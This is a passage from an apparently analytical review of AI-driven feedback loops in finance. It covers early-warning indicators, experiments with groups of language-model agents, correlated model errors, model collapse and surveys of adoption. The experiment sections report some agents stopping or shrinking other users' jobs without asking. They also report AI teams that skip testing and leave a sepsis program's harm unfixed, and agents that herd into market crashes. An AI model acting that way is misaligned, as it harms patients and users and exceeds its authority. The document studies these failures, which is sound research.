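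Stock market data suggest that shocks grow larger before crashes, rather than that markets recover from them more slowly. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found that variance rose before major crashes in three US and two European indices, but autocorrelation showed no clear rise. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, they counted 16 strong signals of rising variability. Five came before the four major crashes and four before lesser crises, but seven were false alarms. The lead time ranged from three months to about five years, so even a correct signal was little help in deciding when to act.

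Results from cryptocurrency markets are more mixed. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied seven collapses in bitcoin futures, in which exchanges forcibly closed the positions of traders who had borrowed too much. The forced sales lowered the price and triggered further closures. Price autocorrelation rose before five of the collapses. It did not rise before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs, because a shock that arrives within minutes has no gradual build-up to detect. One of these two was the largest collapse, in October 2025.

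Garcia Seuma also found that the balance between buying and selling orders became less variable before all six collapses with suitable data. Compared with 300 ordinary periods, the six stood out as a group, but two looked much like ordinary periods, so the signal can't serve as an alarm for a single event. Garcia Seuma did not run the same comparison for price autocorrelation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

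*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that a stable system that collapses by chance can have rising autocorrelation and variance just beforehand, because the final slide fills much of the period measured. A study that looks only at past crashes will therefore make these signals seem more reliable than they are.

The signals can also fail to appear, so a supervisor who sees none can't conclude that the system is far from a tipping point. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which autocorrelation and variance fall before a sudden change. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many variables, stable movements in some of them can hide the slowing in others.

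### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap has the longest record of official use. It is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and that ratio's long-run trend. It measures the debt that builds up through an amplifying loop, in which lending raises property prices and higher prices support more lending, rather than the strength of the loop itself.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) found that a gap above 9 percentage points preceded 80% of 30 crises by no more than three years. The noise-to-signal ratio was 25.7%, so the false-alarm rate in normal periods was about a quarter of the detection rate, or roughly 21%. The share of alarms that are false is higher than this, because normal periods are far more common than periods before crises. If 10 of every 100 periods precede a crisis, the indicator would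 correctly flag 8 of them and wrongly flag about 19 of the other 90, so only about three alarms in ten would be right. The paper therefore overstates reliability when it interprets a similar ratio of 20% as one false call for every five correct ones. Some of the false alarms are merely early, since the gap often signals a crisis five to seven years ahead.

The credit-to-GDP gap is also hard to measure in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap. The debt and income figures changed little, but each new year of data changed the estimate of the past trend. A regulator following the gap would have called for extra bank capital in late 2001 and mid-2003 based on the estimates available then, but not based on the revised ones.

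Evidence from South Africa is more favourable. *The credit gap as a real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (Msiska, Sikhosana and Vermeulen, 2026) found that an estimate of the credit gap using only past data predicted 75% of turning points in the financial cycle since 1980. Turning points are more frequent and usually milder than banking crises, so this is an easier test than predicting crises. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) reports that European authorities don't rely on the gap when they set capital buffers.

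### Serial data on AI outside markets

All these methods need a long, regular record of one quantity. Fleets of AI agents could supply it, because their logs show the time of every failed or blocked action. A Hawkes process needs little more than these times, so a firm could use one to estimate how many further failures each failure triggers. Lee's result matters here because if two monitoring tools log the same failure a moment apart, the model will count the second entry as a new failure triggered by the first. Public records of AI incidents have a similar weakness, since one widely reported incident may prompt people to report others that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

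Slower loops provide much less data. A benefits agency that publishes the AI's share of decisions every quarter would need 27 years to collect 108 observations, and more than four years to collect 17. The share may also rise steadily for reasons unrelated to any loop, such as falling costs. Its changes would then nearly always have the same sign, and Aldridge's test would wrongly indicate an amplifying loop. Subtracting the trend would help, but the latest part of a trend is the hardest to estimate, as with the credit gap. Weekly figures on how often staff overrule the AI would provide 108 observations in about two years, provided the agency did not change the AI or the rules for overruling it during that time.

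## Experiments with groups of AI agents and with retrained models

Researchers have experimented with groups of language-model agents that trade, share resources or build software, and with models retrained on their own output. Market data record only what happened, but an experimenter can change one condition and run the same scenario again. The settings are artificial but the AI systems are real, so the experiments can test conditions that the formal models assume.

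### Price bubbles among trading agents

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built a market in which the agents' instructions state what a share is worth. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% a period and a share pays 0.7 on average, so a share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back all shares at that price. Unlike Aldridge's herding model, this market gives agents an outside measure of value, so a stabilising loop is possible in which they buy below 14 and sell above it.

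Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models in markets of either 20 agents running the same model or 24 agents split between two models. Their price regressions cover 3,211 market-rounds, or roughly 160 markets. The stabilising loop dominated with only some models. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, but with Llama 3.1 70B it was typically more than 10 away from that. With Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version, the difference was only about 0.2.

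The average price across all markets rose well above 14 and then fell back. The amplifying loop worked through the agents' forecasts. A 10% price rise in one period raised the return agents expected over the next ten periods by 4 to 6 percentage points. Agents who expected higher prices bid for more shares, and an excess of bids over offers predicted a higher price in the next period.

Ouyang and Sui then gave every agent in a market the same extra instruction, which encouraged or discouraged one of 20 habits of thought. Without the extra instruction, the average was 16.96.

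| Habit | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating from past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fear of losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

These figures are almost certainly average prices. Ouyang and Sui describe them as scores of the agents' reasoning, but those scores run from 0 to 1. If the figures are prices, discouraging extrapolation removed three quarters of the overpricing, and encouraging talk of a new era nearly tripled it. Most of the instructions had smaller effects. Discouraging a habit lowered the price in nine cases out of 20, and encouraging one raised it in four, counting only changes that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Encouraging one bias, the fear of losses, brought the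 price closer to 14 than any other instruction did.

Other evidence on herding is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of AI agents approach the equilibrium price less closely than markets of people, again with large differences between models. Whether AI traders amplify or stabilise seems to depend on the model and the market, as it did in Fu and colleagues' bank runs.

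### One message to every agent

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails" in the instructions given to commercial trading systems. Their results concern prices and do not show whether a market-wide instruction also makes agents more alike. Greater similarity would do little harm in their market, because the instructions steered agents towards a constant value known to be right.

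A traffic experiment tests the effect of a shared message more directly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives 60 minutes. All agents received the same message each day, and the researchers tested each message in ten runs.

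| Daily message | Median travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Nearly all changed roads every round |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | Swung between the roads, but less widely |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 min | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that others may switch to it | 95 min | About 96% used the same road |

Congestion creates a stabilising loop, since a crowded road is slow and gives drivers a reason to leave. Without a message, far too many agents switched and the crowd moved to the other road, like the overshooting price correction in the delay example. The warning disabled the loop because agents expected others to leave the crowded road and stayed on it themselves, although any one of them could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by switching. This lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended test.

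Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw travel times or the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their choices largely cancelled out. This fits Danielsson's view that human investors are a steadying influence.

The warning's effect varied among models, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku and 5 for Gemini. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, the warned agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so neither newer models nor more reasoning reliably solves the problem.

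Groups did better when their agents received different messages. In groups of 20, trips took 65 minutes when five agents received a warning and the rest received travel times, 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, and 95 when everyone did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of nine agents dividing up work. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 of eight jobs without a number in their instructions, 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.3 when each saw a different one. A supervisor who sends guidance to trading systems might therefore do better to vary or stagger it, though firms may object to unequal treatment.

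### Shared signals that are right or wrong

A message that makes agents behave alike can also stabilise a market if it is accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced random traders with AI agents in a simulated market where the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents received a noisy estimate of the true value, and the price stayed closer to that value when there were more agents.

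Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's input each round, all stating that the estimate was 25–30% too high. This reversed the effect, making the average pricing error five to seven times as large with only AI traders as with only random traders. Similarity thus made the outcome more extreme in both directions, as it does in Basak and colleagues' theory of runs. However, the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how well agents follow instructions. It also had only three runs for each setting.

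In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that the part of each trade not explained by the gap between price and value was more similar between more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p = 0.001) suggests, because the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models and are not independent.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that mixing models gave little protection against crashes in a simulated stock market. After a headline, 200 agents spread across three models crashed the market in 92% of runs, and 400 did so every time. Staggering the agents' trades worked better, but not with larger numbers of agents. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, and 600 crashed it in 97%.

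### Who corrects a team's mistakes

A team that builds software relies on a stabilising loop in which someone tests the product, notices harm and fixes it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this loop works when every team member is an AI agent. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

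Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and typically about 30 runs for each combination. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between team and single agent was only 3 points, the smallest of the five. Testing a model alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

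The next table gives the average improvement in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Only combining a lead with a specification worked reliably across models, and even that left one model 8 points short on the news task. Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible.

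Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover harm, and to try to fix what they discovered. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task. The experimenters assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so these percentages measure only an association.

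A safety lead repairs the loop by giving one agent the job of checking the whole system and the authority to change any part of it. The specification hardly affected testing, but appears to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Both remedies also have drawbacks, because in these tasks more safety always means higher costs or fewer readers. The teams had chosen a different trade-off from the single agent, which doesn't mean they were less competent.

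### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that serve different people who need the same resource. They compared one agent acting for all users with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message each other. The experiment covered 77 scenarios, up to five models and usually 20 runs per scenario. The percentages below are for Claude Opus 5, measured against the best achievable result.

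| Shared resource | One agent for all | One agent per user | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to maximise the value of completed work |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

In the experiment with the computing budget, larger teams left more of the work undone. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Roughly four to seven times per run, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did.

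Delay caused much of the trouble in a fourth setting, where agents arranged a group meal or trip and one user had a special request. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47–67% of cases. The request was honoured in 56–68% of the cases where the agent had seen it in time, compared with 19–36% of the others. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. The request was honoured in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead pay made almost no difference (47%), although a lead had helped greatly with the computing budget, so a remedy has to address the specific step that fails.

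More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other did better than those that could (81% against 70%). This may be because they could already share information through patients' notes and the calendar.

These results favour a central coordinator, but the coordinator in the experiment received every user's request and had no rival to persuade. Competing banks or hospitals would rarely accept this arrangement. A coordinator would also concentrate risk, because one misjudgement would affect all its users at once.

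### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several models protects a system only if they fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the differences between pairs are informative. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

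Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference reflects agreement about who is qualified, so not all of it is error.

Correlation also reduces how much extra models are worth. If N forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of

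N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model, which makes ten of them worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million would be worth less than 1.5. Different models may do no better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

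Majority voting fails for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98% of them. The best single model was right on 91%.

A supervisor who compares models in pairs may also underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

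These correlations matter for oversight when one model checks another, which is itself a stabilising loop. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, it is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If two models each make mistakes 20% of the time (p = 0.2), lowering the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p instead reduces them to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced joint mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, joint mistakes rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one that differs more from the model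 it checks.

These measurements make it hard to assume that a fleet's foundation models fail independently. But they do not yet measure loop gain, because two models that make the same mistake in an exam may still trade differently if their owners have different goals, limits or holdings.

### Models retrained on their own output

Retraining creates a loop when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes work published in 2024 in which Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly in this way gradually lose information about the real data. This is known as model collapse. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model ends up producing the same token (a word or part of a word) every time.

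*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that errors kept growing when each model generation's output replaced the earlier data, but soon levelled off when the experimenters kept the original data and added the output to it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model estimates the average length of a hospital stay from a sample of real records, then generates a sample of the same size. The next model estimates the average from that generated sample, and so on. Each new sample adds random error. The table gives the variance of the total error, with the first model's set at 1.

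| Rule for training data | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Give the original records 10% of the weight | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Give the original records half the weight | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Keep everything and weight it equally | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Under the first rule, each model inherits all of its predecessor's error (a gain of 1) and adds some of its own. If the original records keep a fixed share w of the weight, they pull each new model back towards them, and the gain falls to 1 − w. Under the last rule, old errors persist, but each new batch is a smaller part of the total and so adds less error.

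The rule can decide which loop dominates if models exaggerate what they learn, for instance by producing too many typical cases and too few rare ones. Suppose each model enlarges the inherited error by 10%. With replacement, the gain is 1.1 and the error grows without limit. If the original records keep a fixed share w of the weight, the gain is 1.1·(1 − w), which is below 1 only if w is more than about 9%. A rule that required 5% would therefore leave the amplifying loop dominant, while one that required 20% would make the stabilising pull dominant. Keeping everything with equal weights would not be enough, because the original share shrinks with every generation. The error would keep growing indefinitely, though slowly, by about half over 100 generations.

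*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data still performs worse than one trained on real data alone, so keeping data reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, in line with the example of exaggeration. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses conditions closer to those developers face, in which each generation gets some new real data but the synthetic share keeps rising. It measures the "time to failure", the number of rounds before performance drops below a set level.

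These findings support the version of Bos and Bosi's model in which a store of accurate human text stabilises the system. But archives go out of date, and ten-year-old records would bias a hospital's model towards treatments that doctors have since abandoned. A rule on data would therefore have to ensure a steady supply of new records that no AI has influenced, for example by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice.

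### From simulated groups to institutions

Experiments with small simulated groups are useful for showing which link in a feedback loop a rule acts on, because the experimenter can change the rule and nothing else, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere. Results varied widely between tasks for Mythos Preview and between versions of Llama, so an estimate of loop gain applies only to the model and task tested, and a supervisor would need to repeat the test after each major update.

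Institutions can also respond in ways that these agents can't. A bank can change suppliers, hire staff, sue or lobby for a different rule. In the traffic experiment, when five people briefly shared the roads with 15 warned agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The average trip took 71 minutes, compared with about 96 in groups of agents alone, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Experiments with only AI agents may therefore overstate the total harm and fail to show who would bear it. If the agents had been working for clients, those clients would have had the longer trips.

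Larger experiments are expensive. One run of 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens. Field data would be a better check, but none of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* records how agents at different firms coordinate in a live market. Until firms keep such records in a form that supervisors can compare, these experiments can help supervisors decide which link to watch, but not how large a buffer to require.

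## Surveys of how finance uses AI

The models predict amplification when AI systems drive many decisions, resemble one another, come from few suppliers, act fast, and no longer need human approval. Surveys of financial firms show that AI use is widespread and a few suppliers dominate, but that firms rarely let AI trade or make payments on its own. None of the surveys measures how similarly firms' systems would act.

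### How many firms use AI

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution against comparing these figures directly because the samples differ. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

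Much of this AI is used for minor work. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms rated only about 7% of their systems as "high materiality", meaning among the most important to them, down from 16% in 2024. But the number of such systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled. The share fell because firms added many minor systems, not because they withdrew AI from important work. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems, so the percentage of firms that use AI is a poor guide to how many decisions it influences.

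The European Central Bank's study of November 2026, by Weistroffer, draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Its main adoption figure, from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, is that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points in a year. This probably excludes banks, since *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), gives Eurostat's 2024 figure as 13% of non-financial corporations.

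The study also reports that automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures cover users in general, not financial firms. According to the study, its surveys are not directly comparable because they differ in their definitions of AI, their questions and the populations they cover.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in a September 2026 speech that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, mostly with limited autonomy (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

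Figures that include smaller firms are much lower. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 75% in the regulators' survey. The plan notes that across the economy, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers firms worldwide. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites the report's finding that 81% of firms are adopting AI "at some level", which can include experiments. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey with a similar result and describes a significant gap between firms at an early experimental stage and those that use AI throughout the institution.

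### What firms let AI do

Of the 196 UK firms, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. A firm could report several kinds:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that act within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement.

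No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. Large trading firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

A different definition of autonomy gives a very different result. CIO Dive reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, which is 58% of all the financial firms. This is closer to the UK figure for agents that follow predefined rules than to the 2% for agents with broad autonomy.

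| Firms surveyed | What counted | Share | Does the figure separate experiments from live use? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 UK financial firms, 2026 | Using AI | 86% | No | DIGIT |
| 105 of these firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | Yes, deployed agents only | DIGIT |
| UK finance and real estate firms, 2025 | Having adopted AI | 21% | No | UK government |
| Significant euro area banks | Using generative AI | Nearly 90% | No | The Brussels Times |
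| EU enterprises, 2025 | Using at least one AI technology | 20% | No | EconoTimes |
| Financial firms worldwide | Adopting AI at some level | 81% | No | Raconteur |
| Financial firms | Agents with any autonomy | 58% | Yes, deployed agents only | CIO Dive |

Fast automated trading on AI predictions already exists, and a survey question about agents may miss it. The low figures for agents therefore do not mean that people approve every trade. *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), an assessment of AI by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, found that firms using rule-based trading algorithms were already improving the predictions behind their trades with established AI techniques, such as decision trees. It also found that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use.

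The assessment described the use of AI in credit risk management as at an early stage overall, although some lenders used it to screen applicants and price loans. Insurers already used AI models widely for pricing and underwriting. The committee was concerned that a weakness common to many firms' models could cause all those firms to misprice the same risk.

Human approval is also weaker protection than it seems. Suppose ten banks' AI systems all advise selling a bond, and staff follow the advice nine times out of ten. About nine banks will sell, compared with ten if the systems had acted alone. Approval slows the loop, which gives authorities more time to respond, but it makes banks' decisions more varied only if staff often disagree with the AI.

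### How few suppliers firms depend on

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the systems in the 2026 UK survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53% in two years. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

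The figure for models matters more for feedback loops than the one for cloud services. An outage at a cloud provider can stop many banks at once, but two banks that rent computers from the same company may run different models and trade in opposite directions. If the top three model providers shared their 44% equally, two relationships picked at random would involve the same top-three provider about 6% of the time. The same calculation for the 79% in cloud services gives 21%. Models may be more alike than the 6% suggests, since experiments have found strongly correlated errors between models from different developers.

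The ECB study argues that the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise warns in its foreword of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", but treats this as an operational risk. The July 2024 outage, which was not an AI failure, is an example of this risk and of monoculture without a feedback loop. It disrupted computer systems worldwide and caused about $5.4 billion in losses, according to a Canadian regulators' report cited by Randall (2026) in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

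Firms also know less about AI they buy than AI they build. In the 2026 UK survey, 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank in this position may not notice that an update has made its system react like its rivals' systems.

### The ESRB committee's leading features

Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, in order of importance. The next table matches the top five to the loops they could affect and to the survey evidence.

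| Feature | Possible effect on a loop | Relevant UK survey figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to monitor | Weakens and delays the stabilising loop in which people notice errors and correct them | 24% know suppliers' systems deeply |
| Few providers, and high barriers to entry | Amplifying: a large provider can spend more on its models, which attracts more customers | Top three have 79% of cloud and computing relationships |
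| Similar models | Amplifying: models sell together, the price falls, and they sell again | Top three had 44% of model providers in 2024; nothing on behaviour |
| Too much trust in AI | Amplifying: success in good times builds trust, which encourages risks that pay off while good times last | 81% rely on suppliers' assurances |
| Speed | Shortens each trip round an amplifying loop, so that a correction comes more trips late | At most 9% use or plan agents for trading |

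In their summary, Cecchetti and colleagues support each feature with a mechanism rather than a measurement, and they call for more analysis of how much finance uses AI. The surveys give the strongest support for the first two features. For the third, they count suppliers but do not compare what the models do. The figure for trust is indirect, because a bank can accept a supplier's assurances and still check every output. On speed, the 9% figure shows that few firms plan to let agents trade, but not how quickly existing algorithms react.

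The ranking makes sense in terms of feedback loops, because poor monitoring weakens the response to all the other problems. It also makes the committee's proposed remedies, such as stronger circuit breakers and adjusted capital requirements, harder to set at the right level.

### The Financial Stability Board's warning

On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Randall reports that the letter raised three concerns about AI. Frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Prices of AI-related assets are high, and AI companies and large cloud providers invest in one another, which could amplify losses if prices fall. Many countries also lack rules for managing the release of the most advanced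 models.

Bailey also warned about leverage, or investing with borrowed money, which forms a well-understood amplifying loop. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. If the price falls 10%, the shares are worth $180 and the investor's own stake is $80. To keep the debt equal to the stake, the investor has to sell $20 of shares, which pushes the price down further. An investor who started with the same $100 but borrowed $200 would have to sell $60 to keep the debt at twice the stake.

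This loop concerns AI as an investment, and would exist even if no bank used AI. Regulators can measure prices and debt, but neither shows whether AI systems make similar trades. The warning about cyberattacks is a judgement about what frontier AI may do. Many UK firms share that judgement, with 57% rating the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% expecting it to be high or severe within one to three years. These percentages measure firms' concern rather than the number of successful attacks.

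### Reasons to expect less amplification

The evidence that AI mostly advises people or does internal work is fairly strong because it comes from several sources. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Canadian institutions have focused mainly on lower-risk uses such as improving efficiency, according to *FIFAI II*, a report by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, on an October 2025 workshop of over 50 experts.

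The workshop report also argues that AI traders should be less likely to herd in Canada, because institutions there have developed their own trading models instead of relying on outside suppliers. The argument is reasonable, but models built separately can still learn from the same market data. In a poll that let each expert choose two answers, 44% named autonomous AI's influence on markets as a significant contributor to systemic risk, and 30% named interdependencies and feedback loops.

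AI may also improve risk management. In the 2024 UK survey, 64% of firms used AI to detect fraud or planned to within three years, and 62% used it or planned to use it for cybersecurity in the same period. These uses can strengthen a stabilising loop, since new kinds of fraud leave data that a model can use to learn to block them. The ECB study adds that AI could help banks assess borrowers. The surveys only partly support these claims, because they record uses and expected benefits but do not compare losses at firms with and without AI.

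### What no survey measures

The most important missing number is how alike firms' AI-driven decisions are under stress. Suppose 105 firms of equal size each place one order, equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, and let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' orders. As a share of the imbalance if all firms acted as one, the typical gap between buying and selling is

√[(1 + 104ρ)/105]

This is 10% if the firms decide independently, 33% if ρ is 0.1, and 78% if ρ is 0.6. Surveys of all three markets could return identical answers about AI use, autonomy and suppliers. The correlation could also be higher in a crisis than in calm conditions.

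The direct way to compare how firms' AI systems would trade under stress would be to give them all the same scenario and record what each would trade, how much and how soon. The closest official work to this is Project Logos, in which the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements study AI agents acting as portfolio managers in simulated markets. How far its results apply to real markets will depend on how closely those agents resemble the ones that firms use.

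No survey measures how often staff reject the AI's advice, or whether they do so less under pressure. The UK survey also counts firms rather than the money they manage, so the two firms with broadly autonomous agents could manage very little or a great deal. Surveys of regulated firms also miss the agents that belong to their customers, so a bank that correctly reports using no autonomous AI could still face a run by its customers' agents. Barr and the workshop report both warn that such agents could make deposits less stable.

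Outside finance, the available figures are less detailed. Eurostat's 20% figure does not distinguish a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot from one that lets AI run a production line, and it does not show how many firms rely on the same model.

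## What trading halts and capital buffers did in practice

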